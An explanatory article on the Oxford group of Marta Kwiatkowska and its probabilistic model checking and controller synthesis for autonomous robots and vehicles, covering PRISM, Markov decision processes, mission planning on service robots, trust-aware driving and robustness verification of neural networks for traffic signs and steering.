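# Verification and controller synthesis for autonomous robots and vehicles in Marta Kwiatkowska's Oxford group

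## The group, its programmes and how probabilistic model checking works

Marta Kwiatkowska's research group at the University of Oxford develops mathematical methods for calculating how likely an autonomous robot or vehicle is to carry out its task safely, and for constructing controllers with a calculated probability of success. Its main method, probabilistic model checking, automatically computes the probability or expected cost of a stated behaviour in a model. The model includes both chance factors the robot cannot control, such as a person blocking a corridor or a noisy sensor, and the decisions left open to the robot.

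Testing covers only some of the things that can happen to a robot. In *Marta Kwiatkowska*, the overview of her research on Oxford's website, Kwiatkowska writes that model checking explores every execution of a system and so, "unlike testing, amounts to a mathematical proof". Because the proof is about a model of the robot, it applies to the robot itself only as far as the model is correct.

### People and tools

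Kwiatkowska came to Oxford in 2007 from the University of Birmingham, where she had supervised the doctorates of her two most regular co-authors on this subject, Gethin Norman and David Parker. Norman finished his doctorate in 1997, worked in her Oxford group from 2007 to 2010 and later moved to the University of Glasgow. Parker started his in 1998 and, as part of his thesis, created PRISM, the group's model checker, which was first officially released in 2001. Kwiatkowska led the project in its early years, and Parker says on his Oxford home page that he now leads its development. He held a research post on one of her Oxford projects between 2010 and 2015, partly alongside his work at Birmingham. He took up his present post at Oxford only in September 2022, so several results that now look like Oxford work began elsewhere, including his papers on learned controllers with Edoardo Bacci, a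 doctoral student at Birmingham until 2021.

PRISM takes a description of a system written in PRISM's modelling language, builds a probabilistic model from it and answers queries about the model. By February 2026, outside research teams had published more than 700 papers that use PRISM. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker shared the 2024 Test-of-Time Tool Award for PRISM from ETAPS, a group of European software conferences. A second tool, PRISM-games, handles models with several agents.

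The roboticists Nick Hawes and Bruno Lacerda began publishing with Parker in 2014, when all three were at Birmingham. Hawes and Lacerda later moved to the Oxford Robotics Institute, part of the engineering department. Their planning software for mobile robots builds on PRISM but was developed outside Kwiatkowska's team. Rui Yan worked in her team from 2021 to 2024, according to the staff list in the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska*. Yan is the first author of the team's main papers on agents that perceive through neural networks.

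### Two research programmes

The group began substantial work on robots with Mobile Autonomy, a programme grant (EP/M019918/1) from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. Paul Newman of the engineering department led it, with Ingmar Posner, Niki Trigoni and Kwiatkowska as co-investigators. According to The Engineer, the grant was worth £5m and the partners included Network Rail, Nissan and the UK Space Agency. The group's list, the University of Oxford's *Research Projects*, dates the grant from 2015 to 2020.

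The programme covered only robots that move on the ground, and its practical work centred on "flagships". According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mobile Autonomy*, each flagship linked a line of research to one real machine, such as a self-driving car, and had its own demonstrations and field of use. Planned applications included personal transport, logistics and the inspection of sites such as nuclear plants. The flagships were meant to make the separate lines of research work together on one machine.

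Kwiatkowska's part of the University of Oxford's *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant* was a theme called Safety, Trust and Integrity. The plan was to develop a framework for guaranteeing that a robot meets its design objectives, from safety to energy use, and eventually for generating embedded software that is correct by construction. Her research overview lists two narrower topics as the current work under the grant: safety verification for neural networks and the formal modelling of trust between people and robots.

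The next programme, FUN2MODEL, centred on neural networks. It is an Advanced Grant of about €2.4m from the European Research Council, Kwiatkowska's second after VERIWARE (2010–2016). It funded most of the group's later work on the subject. According to the University of Oxford's *Projects*, it started on 1 October 2019 as a five-year project, with Parker as external collaborator. The name refers to a move from "function-based" AI, in which a network learns associations such as image to label, to "model-based" reasoning about decisions and their consequences. The European Commission's project record, CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, lists the project's objectives as verification and synthesis for decisions based on machine learning, a game-based framework for several agents, a way to reason about large systems part by part,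 and case studies. The software was to extend PRISM where practical.

A five-year project starting in October 2019 would have ended on 30 September 2024, but FUN2MODEL appears to have run longer, since the University of Oxford lists three research associates with FUN2MODEL posts into 2025. Several grants have since taken up parts of the subject, but none is a clear successor. Kwiatkowska is a co-investigator on an EPSRC project on the mathematical foundations of AI that runs from 2024 to 2029. Parker began a project in 2025 with his Oxford colleague Nobuko Yoshida under Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. In robotics, the Oxford Robotics Institute's *From Sensing to Collaboration* announces a later five-year EPSRC programme whose team includes Hawes, Newman and Posner but not Kwiatkowska.

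### Models, policies and queries

The basic model in all this work is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022), a review of the field, defines an MDP by a finite set of states (one of them initial), a finite set of actions, and a transition function δ. If action a is available in state s, δ(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. Labels such as "goal" and "hazard" mark the states that a requirement refers to.

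Their running example is a robot on a grid of six cells, with one state for each cell. In one cell, the robot can go east or southeast. If it chooses east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

The MDP does not specify which action the robot takes. A policy, also called a strategy or controller, is a rule that chooses the next action, or a probability distribution over actions, based on everything that has happened so far. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A finite-memory policy also depends on a mode, which comes from a finite set and is updated at each step. Once a policy is fixed, only chance affects what happens, so every event has a definite probability.

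Queries come in two main forms. P queries concern probabilities. For example, P≥0.8 [F≤10 goal] requires the robot to reach its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. R queries concern the expected value of a quantity that accumulates along the way. The review calls this quantity a reward, though it is often something to keep low, such as energy used or steps taken. Either form can return a number instead of yes or no. For instance, Pmax=? [¬hazard U goal] gives the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching the goal without first entering a hazard.

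A requirement like P≥0.8 [F≤10 goal] can be used for verification, which checks whether it holds under every policy, or for synthesis, which looks for one policy under which it holds. For a requirement of the form "at least p", verification means computing the minimum probability over all policies, and synthesis means computing the maximum. Verification suits choices that someone else will make or that the designer has not fixed yet. Most of the robotics work uses synthesis because it suits choices that the robot makes itself.

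### A worked example and value iteration

If the robot keeps trying to move east until it reaches the next cell, it fails k times in a row with probability 0.4^k, so it arrives within k attempts with probability 1 − 0.4^k. That is 0.6 for one attempt, 0.84 for two, 0.936 for three and 0.9744 for four. A requirement that the robot arrive within three attempts with at least 95% probability therefore fails, but it holds if four attempts are allowed.

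The expected number of attempts, e, satisfies e = 1 + 0.4e, because the robot always makes one attempt and with probability 0.4 is then back where it started. This gives e = 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

Now suppose the robot may also wait. Verifying that it eventually arrives with probability at least 0.95 fails, because under one permitted policy the robot waits for ever and arrives with probability 0. Synthesis succeeds, because under the policy of always moving east the robot arrives with probability 1.

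Larger models need an algorithm. Probabilistic model checkers mostly use value iteration, which scales better than the alternatives, such as linear programming. To find the maximum probability of reaching a goal, the program gives each goal state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then updates all the non-goal states again and again by the rule

v_new(s) = max over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · v_old(s′),

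where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Hazard states stay at 0 if the robot must avoid them. After n rounds the value of a state is the best probability of reaching the goal from there within n steps. In the small example the rule becomes v_new = 0.6 + 0.4 · v_old, and it produces the same series as before: 0.6, 0.84, 0.936 and so on. Recording which action gave the maximum yields the policy. For expected costs the program first has to find the states from which the robot reaches its target with probability 1, because elsewhere the expected cost of getting there is infinite.

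If the number of steps is limited, the calculation ends after that many rounds. Otherwise the values only approach the true answer from below, and the program needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose a move that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is repeated until it works. The first round would change the value by 0.001, so a program that stopped as soon as changes fell below 0.01 would report a probability of about 0.001, when the true probability is 1. Such an underestimate is harmless for the chance of success but dangerous for the chance of a collision. Researchers have therefore developed variants with sound error bounds. One of these, interval iteration, approaches the answer from above and below at once. Parker and colleagues added it to PRISM in 2017.

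The 0.6 is an input that someone has to estimate from data or from knowledge of the robot. The review by Kwiatkowska and colleagues also covers interval MDPs, in which a transition has a range of probabilities and the requirement must hold for every value in the range. If the eastward move is known only to succeed with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, the worst-case probability of success within four attempts is 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375, so the 95% requirement, which held at 0.6, fails.

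### Requirements that unfold over time

Some missions only require a robot to reach a goal, but many real ones involve order, repetition or a condition that must always hold. The group expresses these in linear temporal logic (LTL). Its main operators are X (in the next step), U (until), F (eventually) and G (always), and they can be nested. G F a means that the robot visits a repeatedly, forever, as on a patrol. G (a → F b) means that whenever a occurs, b eventually follows. Much of the robotics work uses only co-safe LTL, the part of the logic whose requirements, if met, are met within a finite number of steps. F (a ∧ F b), "visit a and then b", is co-safe, but the patrol requirement G F a is not.

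Value iteration cannot handle such a formula directly, because the current cell does not show how much of the mission the robot has completed. The model checker therefore translates the formula into an automaton, which reads the labels of the cells the robot passes through and records its progress. For "visit a and then b", the automaton needs three states: looking for a, looking for b, and done. The model checker then combines the automaton with the MDP into a product model, whose states are pairs of a cell and an automaton state. With six cells and three automaton states, there are at most 18 pairs. The mission is again to reach certain states, in this case any pair containing "done", so value iteration applies as before. The resulting policy chooses each action based on both the cell and the automaton state, which serves as the robot's memory.

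A task such as patrolling has no "done" state, so the tool needs a method that handles full LTL. It uses a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects an infinite run according to which automaton states the run visits infinitely often. The tool searches the product of the robot's model and this automaton for end components, which are sets of states that the robot can remain in for ever under some policy. It then computes the highest probability of reaching an end component in which the requirement holds.

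The running time of the whole procedure is polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Mission formulas tend to be short, so in practice the size of the model is often the tighter limit. Each added variable, such as a battery level or the state of a door, multiplies the number of states.

### When the robot cannot see its state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), unlike the models described so far, the robot may not know which state it is in. In the version that Kwiatkowska and colleagues use, each state has an observation, and the robot sees only the observation. Two states with the same observation must allow the same actions, since otherwise the robot could tell them apart by checking which actions are available. A policy must choose the same action after any two histories that look the same to the robot.

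The review returns to the grid robot and makes two cells, s3 and s5, indistinguishable because of poor localisation. To reach the goal without entering the hazard, the robot has to go east from s3 but south from s5. A memoryless deterministic policy must use the same action in both cells, and its probability of success is zero whether that action is east or south. A policy with memory of past moves does better by going east twice, which raises the chance that the robot is in s5, and then turning south.

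Such a policy tracks a belief, which is the probability distribution over states given everything the robot has observed and done. Suppose that the robot starts in s3, that moving east takes it to s5 with the earlier example's probability of 0.6, and that further moves east leave it in s5 once it is there. Its belief in s5 is then 0.6 after one attempt and 0.84 after two. If it turns south after the second attempt, it does so from the wrong cell with probability 0.16. A third attempt would cut this to 0.064, and each further attempt would reduce it again. The probability of success can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy reaches 1, because a robot that keeps moving east forever to improve its odds never turns south.

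A POMDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, and in that MDP the robot always knows its state. Although there are uncountably many beliefs, the problem is solvable for a fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, it is undecidable whether some policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every POMDP.

Tools therefore return bounds on the true value. PRISM picks a finite grid of beliefs, solves the problem approximately at those points, and reports a lower and an upper bound, along with a policy. If the requirement is a probability of at least 0.9 and the lower bound on the best achievable probability is 0.92, the requirement can be met. If the bounds are 0.85 and 0.95, the result is inconclusive. The user can then refine the grid and run the analysis again, although no refinement scheme will settle every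 case.

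## Planning missions for mobile robots

A service robot in an office building has to decide which corridor to take, which doors to try and what to do when a door is closed. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner that makes these decisions by probabilistic model checking and has run for months on real robots.

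Lacerda and Hawes wrote this work with Parker and Fatma Faruq of Birmingham. Kwiatkowska is not an author, but the work is connected to her group through Parker and through PRISM, which computes the policies. The funding came from STRANDS, a European project on robots that run for long periods; a British research hub on robotics for nuclear sites; and a project under DARPA, the US defence research agency.

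### From a map to a policy

The designer first draws a topological map of the places that matter for the robot's tasks, with edges linking those it can drive between directly. Each edge has a driving routine, such as ordinary laser-guided driving or a special routine for narrow doorways. Some edges are guarded, meaning that the robot must do something else first, such as check that a door is open.

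Each time the robot drives along an edge, it records whether it arrived and how long it took. A separate statistical model uses these records to predict the probability of each outcome and the expected travel time for any time of day. In one example, a robot driving along a corridor at nine in the morning arrives with probability 0.7, ends up somewhere else with probability 0.2 because it had to steer around people, and gets stuck and needs human help with probability 0.1. At lunchtime, when the corridor is more crowded, the probability of getting stuck rises to 0.4 and the expected time for an attempt rises from 8.5 to 12 seconds.

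To plan a mission, the program builds an MDP from the predictions for one moment. A state of this MDP records where the robot is and whether each guarded edge is open, closed or not yet checked. Other actions, such as searching a room for an object, add their own variables. Leaving the time out of the state keeps the model small enough for the robot to plan while it is in service, but the probabilities can go out of date during a long mission. In the basic model, a door also stays as the robot found it, although in reality people open and close doors all day. In one variant, the robot has to check an open door again if it does not go through at once.

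The designer writes the mission in co-safe LTL. PRISM combines the automaton for the mission with the MDP, as described in the previous section, and computes a policy. Another program translates the policy into commands for ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. After each action, this program matches what happened to one of the outcomes in the model and looks up the next action. The policy already covers the case of a closed door, so the robot does not need a new plan when it reaches one.

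### Three objectives in order of priority

A policy that only maximises the probability of success gives a robot no guidance once success is impossible. If a robot has to check three offices and finds the first one closed, the probability of completing the mission is zero whatever it does next, so the policy does not favour checking the other two over stopping. When Lacerda and colleagues tested this kind of policy, the robot stopped at that point.

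Their planner therefore ranks three objectives: maximising the probability of completing the mission, then maximising the progress made on it, and then minimising the expected time. The algorithm is a nested form of value iteration that stores a value for each objective in every state, and uses a lower objective only to choose between actions that are equal on all the higher ones.

Progress is the reduction in distance to "done" in the automaton, a definition that works for any co-safe formula. Each step between two automaton states counts as log₂(N/n), where N is the number of possible combinations of labels and n is the number that trigger the step, so a step that few combinations trigger counts as harder. The distance from a state is the smallest total over all routes to "done".

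In the mission "visit b and c, and avoid a until then", the three labels give eight combinations. If the robot has already visited b, any of the four combinations that include c finishes the mission, so the distance is log₂(8/4) = 1. At the start, only the two combinations that include both b and c finish it in one step, so the distance is log₂(8/2) = 2. Visiting b first therefore counts as one unit of progress. Counting steps alone would give a distance of 1 in both cases, so visiting b would not count as progress.

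In the paper's main example, a robot must visit three rooms, each behind a door that is open with probability 0.9. It must also avoid one spot, for instance because it would block a fire exit there. The direct route to some of the rooms includes an edge on which the robot strays into that spot with probability 0.2. Driving along any other edge always succeeds. If the robot avoids the risky edge, it completes the mission whenever all three doors are open, so its probability of success is 0.9³ = 0.729. Using the edge once would reduce this to 0.8 × 0.729, or about 0.583. Since success ranks above time, the policy sends the robot on a detour.

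The mission is expected to take 17.27 seconds. This is the average of 18.27 seconds when it succeeds and 14.58 seconds when it fails, weighted by the probabilities of success (0.729) and failure (0.271). Failures take less time because a robot that finds a door closed has fewer rooms to enter. The two separate figures are more useful than the average to a scheduler that has to decide when the robot will be free again.

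The example also shows how much difference the second objective makes. A robot that tries the rooms one at a time and stops at the first closed door visits 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.44 rooms on average, while one that continues to the remaining rooms visits 2.7. The difference is small because the doors are usually open. If each were open only half the time, the averages would be 0.875 and 1.5.

Other researchers had handled missions that may prove impossible by assigning a penalty to each part the robot skips. This is more flexible, since a designer can let the robot enter a forbidden area to reach an important room. But the model must include every possible combination of skips, and when Lacerda and colleagues adapted the method to MDPs, it ran out of memory on a building with eight rooms. Kwiatkowska and Morteza Lahijanian had published a more compact version in 2016, in which the robot may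 substitute one event for another at a set penalty, but the designer must know in advance which substitutions make sense.

A user cannot tell from an expected time how likely the robot is to meet a deadline. In *Multi-objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees*, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2017) used an extension of PRISM to generate policies with a guaranteed probability of finishing a task within a time limit, while the robot also tries to meet less important goals.

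### Evidence from working robots

The largest site where the planner ran was an innovation centre in Milton Keynes, covering more than 2,000 square metres. The map had 94 places and four doors at which the robot had to wait for someone to let it through. One task was to collect an object from a sender and deliver it to a receiver, or bring it back if the receiver did not take it. The robot then had to drive to one of several waiting places so that it did not stand awkwardly beside the last person it had dealt with. The MDP had 10,976 states, and its product with the automaton had 16,672. Building the model, solving it and producing an executable policy took less than seven seconds in total.

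The number of doors limits the method, because each door multiplies the number of states by up to three. Four doors have 81 combinations, and ten have 59,049. In simulated tests by Lacerda and colleagues, solution time grew mostly because of the size of the building model. Pursuing three objectives instead of one added noticeable time only in the largest cases.

The long-term trials were part of the STRANDS project. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports on four deployments in 2014 and 2015, two in the offices of a security company in Tewkesbury and two in a care home in Vienna. The robots operated for a combined 104 days, covered 116 km and completed 8,444 tasks. The longest continuous run lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding. By 2019, robots using the MDP model of Lacerda and colleagues had run for more than eight months in total.

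Planning was only one reason the robots kept running for so long. They also restarted crashed software and returned to a charging station automatically. When they got stuck, they had a list of recovery actions to try, some of which involved asking a person nearby for help. In the 2015 deployments, they tried 1,700 times to recover after failing to find a path, and succeeded 707 times. The MDP instead used the record of past failures to steer the robot away from edges where it tended to get stuck. Hawes and colleagues did not run a comparison without the MDP, so how much it contributed is unknown.

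Neither paper compares the guaranteed probability of success with the share of missions that succeeded. For the delivery task, Lacerda and colleagues give the size of the model and the planning time but no success rate. The deployments are good evidence that a robot can compute and follow such policies in a busy building for months. They do not establish that a mission with a calculated success probability of 0.729 succeeds about 73% of the time, which depends on how well the learned probabilities match conditions in the building.

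The team's next steps, listed in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *mission planning for mobile robots with probabilistic guarantees*, included work on adding radiation and underwater currents to the models, and on guarantees for a whole fleet that could still be computed for tens of robots.

### Trading energy against safety

Kwiatkowska's own papers on robot planning mostly deal with narrower problems. The earliest of the four considered here came from a collaboration with Paul Newman and Ingmar Posner, her partners in the Mobile Autonomy programme. *Resource-Performance Trade-off Analysis for Mobile Robot Design* (Lahijanian, Svorenova and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot can reasonably switch off its localisation system, which tells it accurately where it is. Switching it off saves energy, but the robot then has to rely on rough estimates of its own movement and may drift into an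 obstacle.

The robot follows a fixed series of waypoints and decides at each one whether localisation should be on. In principle, its belief about its position depends on every earlier decision, so the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the length of the route. The controller's behaviour prevents this growth. Whenever localisation is on, the controller brings the robot close to the waypoint and the belief settles into a known shape, provided the robot has not already hit something. The belief then depends only on the current waypoint and the last one at which localisation was on. For a route with n waypoints, this gives an MDP with (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 + 3 states, or 381 states for 26 waypoints.

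Lacerda and colleagues rank their objectives in advance. Lahijanian and colleagues instead compute a Pareto front, the combinations of energy use, collision probability and probability of reaching the target in which no value can improve without another getting worse. The designer picks a point on the front, and PRISM generates a schedule that achieves it.

On a simulated route between narrow obstacles, the results were:

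| Schedule | Reaches target | Collides | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation always on | 1 | 0 | 22,477 |
| Cheapest with no loss of safety | 1 | 0 | 8,936 |
| Small loss of safety accepted | 0.970 | 0.030 | 5,959 |
| Localisation always off | 0.769 | 0.087 | 4,396 |

The second schedule, which turns localisation on only near obstacles and just before the target, uses 60% less energy than the first and gives the same guarantees. Most of the saving comes from the shorter trip, since the localisation system itself uses only 3,596 of the first schedule's 22,477 joules. With localisation on, the robot waits at each waypoint until its position estimate settles. At an assumed 42 watts for the motors and computer, the trip takes about 450 seconds with localisation always on and about 190 seconds under the second schedule.

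The researchers simulated 500 trips for each of several schedules, and the averages came within 3% of the calculated values. For ten further points on the fronts, the difference was at most 4%. These simulations check the reduction to an MDP, but they use the same assumptions about noise as the calculation. The researchers also drove a planetary rover across a cluttered meeting room under two schedules. One kept localisation on throughout, and the other used it only at the start and near the end, for a calculated energy saving of 24% and collision probability of 1%. The paper shows only one path for each schedule, and testing a collision probability of 1% would take hundreds of trips.

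The same analysis can help to choose hardware. Another simulated robot could make a safe trip in 119 seconds with a computer costing about $700, or in 126 seconds with one costing about $600. The cheaper computer is therefore enough if the time limit is 130 seconds, but not if it is 120.

### Drivers and pedestrians

In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) planned routes for an automated car whose driver can take over at any time. Drivers are more likely to take over if they do not trust the car. The car cannot observe trust, so they modelled it as the hidden part of a POMDP, on a scale from 1 to 7. The car updates its belief about the driver's trust based on the incidents on the road, how well it handles them and whether the driver takes over. The model's probabilities came from an earlier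 online study with 100 participants.

The missions are written in an extension of co-safe LTL that can also refer to beliefs. One mission was to visit three junctions in order without trust falling too low, and to arrive at the last with a probability of at least 0.5 that trust is 6 or higher. The method combines the belief version of the POMDP with an automaton for the mission and computes upper and lower bounds on the best probability of success. For two missions, the calculated maximum probabilities were 0.836 and 0.729.

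They then tested the policies with 21 people in a driving simulator, in one of the few studies in this line of work that compares a calculated probability with what happened. The missions succeeded for 18 and 17 of the 21 participants (86% and 81%), which the researchers take as validation. Both rates are above the calculated maximum, which no policy can exceed if the model is right, but with so few participants the excess could easily be chance. A result of 18 out of 21 is compatible with a true success rate from about 64% to 97%. The test would have revealed a badly wrong model, but it is too small to confirm the calculated figures closely. Routes planned with trust in mind met the requirements 85% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the shortest routes.

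A robot crossing a crowded square has no reliable probabilities for where each pedestrian will go. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) predicted people's paths with an existing kind of neural network and used conformal prediction to add a safety margin based on the network's recent errors. In their example, the robot uses the last 30 errors to set a radius that should cover the next error with probability 0.95. Here, that radius equals the largest of the 30 errors. If an error exceeds the radius, the method sets the next radius more cautiously.

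The robot must avoid the circles around the predicted positions. Before each move, a filter called a shield works out which actions would keep the robot out of all the circles for the next three steps, from every position it might currently be in, however unlikely. The shield removes the other actions, and a sampling-based planner chooses among those that remain.

They tested the method in simulated grid worlds, with 35 to 200 pedestrians moving along paths recorded from real people. The target was to keep a minimum distance at least 95% of the time. With the shield, the robot did so 95.1% to 98.8% of the time, compared with 87.2% to 94.4% without it. Planning took 0.35 seconds per step instead of 0.28. In the densest crowd, the trip took almost twice as long.

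The guarantee concerns the average share of time that the robot keeps its distance, not the probability that it completes a whole trip without a violation. In the most crowded setting, the required distance was half a grid cell, but the closest approach to a pedestrian averaged about a quarter of a cell, so a typical trip broke the rule at some point. The proof also assumes that the planner's sampled beliefs are accurate. The recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot, whereas real ones would.

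### Uncertainty without probabilities

Sometimes a designer knows the probability of one failure but has no basis for estimating the probability of another. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, including Parker and Kwiatkowska, 2025) combines the two cases in one model. An action leads with a known probability to a set of states instead of a single state, and the designer assumes nothing about which of those states the robot ends up in.

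Their example is a robot on a map of hexagonal cells. When it drives forward, the move works with probability 0.8. Which of two cells it then enters depends on its exact position in the current cell, which its sensors cannot determine. With probability 0.1 each, it drifts into one of two other cells. A robust policy maximises the probability of success in the worst case, so the value of driving forward is

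0.8 × min(v₁, v₂) + 0.1 × v₃ + 0.1 × v₄,

where each v is the value of one of the four cells. If v₁ is 0.9, v₂ is 0.5 and the other two are 1, the guaranteed value is 0.6. A designer who assumed that the first two cells were equally likely would calculate 0.76, a figure that the robot might not achieve.

The method covers full LTL, including endless tasks such as patrols. The usual search for end components does not apply directly when the outcome within a set is open, so the method instead computes a "winning region", a set of states that the robot can aim for as it would for an ordinary goal. A worst-case version of value iteration then finds the best policy for reaching that region. The method also keeps the product model smaller by using a type of automaton that is usually smaller than the Rabin automata described earlier. The paper reports efficiency gains in a case study on the hexagonal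 map.

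## Guarantees for neural networks that perceive and steer

The planners that run on mobile robots work from an explicit model. A self-driving car also has to recognise signs and traffic lights in camera images, and engineers use neural networks for this. Some developers also train a network to choose the steering angle or acceleration. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers called weights. The network contains no readable rules to check, so Kwiatkowska's group and its collaborators try to prove statements about its outputs instead.

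### Local robustness and traffic signs

Verification needs a precise requirement, and nobody can write "give every image the label that a person would give it" as a formula. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) replaced it with a requirement about one image at a time. A network f is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same label to every image within a distance d of x:

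f(y) = f(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ d.

An image in this region with a different label is an adversarial example. The user chooses d, which should be small enough that a person would give every image in the region the same label. The user also chooses the kinds of change to consider, such as scratches or a different camera angle. Local robustness does not require the label to be right, so a network that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign throughout the region is robust there.

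Pixels take a limited number of values, so the region contains a finite number of images. A program could in principle check them all, but in practice there are far too many. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits.

The researchers' tool, DLV, shrinks the search by dividing the numbers into groups, called features, and treating the groups as independent. For twenty numbers that can each take two values, splitting them into two groups of ten reduces the combinations to check from 2²⁰, or about a million, to 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048. Each layer of the network computes a new set of numbers from the previous one, and DLV works through the layers in order, applying its changes to these intermediate numbers and making finer changes in later layers. When a change alters the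 label, DLV works backwards to an image that produces it.

The finer changes can reveal a differently labelled point that coarser ones miss. In a small test, Huang and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. DLV first checked one point and eight neighbours one unit away, and all nine had the same label. It then made finer changes in the next layer and found a point with the other label.

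If the steps are small enough, the search will find any adversarial example in the region. But confirming this condition is not feasible for a large network, and DLV uses an approximate version to save time. An adversarial example from DLV is conclusive, but a verdict of "safe" depends on the approximations and covers only one image and the chosen changes.

The researchers tested DLV on a network that sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes. In about 20 minutes, DLV altered a stop sign so that the network labelled it a speed limit of 30 with 79% confidence. Within seconds, it altered a speed limit of 80 so that the network labelled it a limit of 30 with 99% confidence. DLV also made a much larger network, with 138 million weights, label a street sign a "bird house" by changing 0.2% of the numbers in the second layer. For another street sign, it found no adversarial example among changes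 to 20,000 numbers, but these are only 0.6% of the layer, so most possible changes remain unchecked.

### Traffic lights and the pixel objection

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presented a method that needs only the network's outputs, whereas DLV needs access to the inside of the network. A standard image-processing algorithm first picks out the prominent features of the image. The program then treats the search for changes that produce a wrong label as a game in which one player picks a feature and the other picks a pixel near it and sets its colour values to the maximum or minimum. It plays many games, partly at random, and concentrates on the moves that have produced a wrong label with the fewest changes.

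They tested the winning entry in a public competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard photographs, a network that was more than 90% accurate. Each image consisted of 37,632 numbers, and changing an average of 4.85 of them, or one or two pixels, was enough to change the label. The search took 0.3 seconds per image. In one photograph, altering a single pixel made the network label a red light green with 90% confidence. The researchers then ran the program on the test images that the network had not labelled green, about 500 in all, and it found changes that made the network label every one of them green.

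In theory the method can also prove robustness. If the network's confidence cannot change too quickly between similar images, checking a fine enough grid of images rules out adversarial examples between the grid points. But for photographs of ordinary size, the game has roughly 50,000¹⁰⁰ states, so in practice the method is a test, and failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

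The usual objection to such results is that real driving conditions do not alter single pixels. Wicker and colleagues call their own example "somewhat artificial", because a car would also use other sensors. Lu and colleagues had argued that adversarial examples were no concern in practice because they stop working when the camera moves. In reply, Wicker and colleagues altered a photograph of a traffic light in Oxford, printed it and photographed the print from several angles and distances. A widely used object-recognition network still labelled the lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens. This shows that an adversarial example can survive camera movement, but the test used only one printed picture and does not show that such a pattern would ever appear on a real traffic light.

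Another reply is that if changing one pixel changes a network's label, nobody can assume that dirt or sensor noise is harmless. But a network could pass every test of small changes and still fail in fog, which changes almost every pixel by a large amount.

To address the objection, more recent tests use realistic changes. *TigAug* (2025), for example, tests traffic-light detectors with a range of image transformations. One shifts the colour tone of the light, whereas earlier researchers painted the bulb a single flat colour. These tests are closer to real driving conditions, but they only sample the possible changes and prove nothing about a whole region.

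### A network that steers a simulated car

A wrong label matters only if the car then does something dangerous, so *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) measured how often a car stays safe when a neural network steers it. The network receives a small greyscale image from a front camera and outputs a steering angle. The car drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

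The network is Bayesian, so its weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. For any image, the program can draw many sets of weights and measure how closely the resulting steering angles agree. With an obstacle straight ahead, half of the draws may give a left turn and half a right turn. A controller that took the average would drive into the obstacle, but the disagreement shows that the decision is unreliable.

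To estimate the probability that the car stays safe for a whole drive, the researchers run the simulator n times and count the safe runs. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs they need. The estimate is within θ of the true probability, with confidence of at least 1 − γ, if

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

The paper uses the same formula and attributes it to Chernoff. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, both θ and γ are 0.05, so n must exceed 200 × ln 40 = 737.8, which means 738 runs. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the simulator. Raising the confidence to 99% increases it to only 1,060, but reducing the error to 0.01 at 95% confidence increases it to 18,445.

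The formula therefore requires many runs for rare events. Estimating a collision probability to within one in 10,000 would take about 184 million runs. Other formulas need fewer runs when failures are rare. For example, about 30,000 runs without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below one in 10,000.

In one experiment, the car had to take the first exit from a roundabout without leaving its lane. The researchers compared three ways of approximating the distribution of the network's weights, and trained all the networks in clear weather at noon. Across different kinds of weather, the estimated probabilities of safe driving were 0.77 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 0.91 for variational inference and 0.58 for Monte Carlo dropout, each with a margin of 0.05. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, and its overall estimate was 0.87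 when rain was excluded. Including rain lowered that estimate by almost six times the margin. The margin covers only the error from running a limited number of simulations, not the choice of conditions.

A second experiment used the disagreement between draws as a warning signal. The car approached a stationary vehicle from 40 metres away. If fewer than 70% of the draws were close to the chosen steering angle, the car slowed and alerted the driver. Below 60%, it braked and handed over control. In unfamiliar conditions, this raised the estimated probability of avoiding a collision from 0 to 0.90. In the conditions it was trained for, the car was always safe and never handed over control.

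### Bounding the failures of a learned policy

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, with rewards for good results. Bacci and Parker's *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed how to compute an upper limit on the probability that such a policy fails within a given number of steps. FUN2MODEL funded the work, but Kwiatkowska is not an author.

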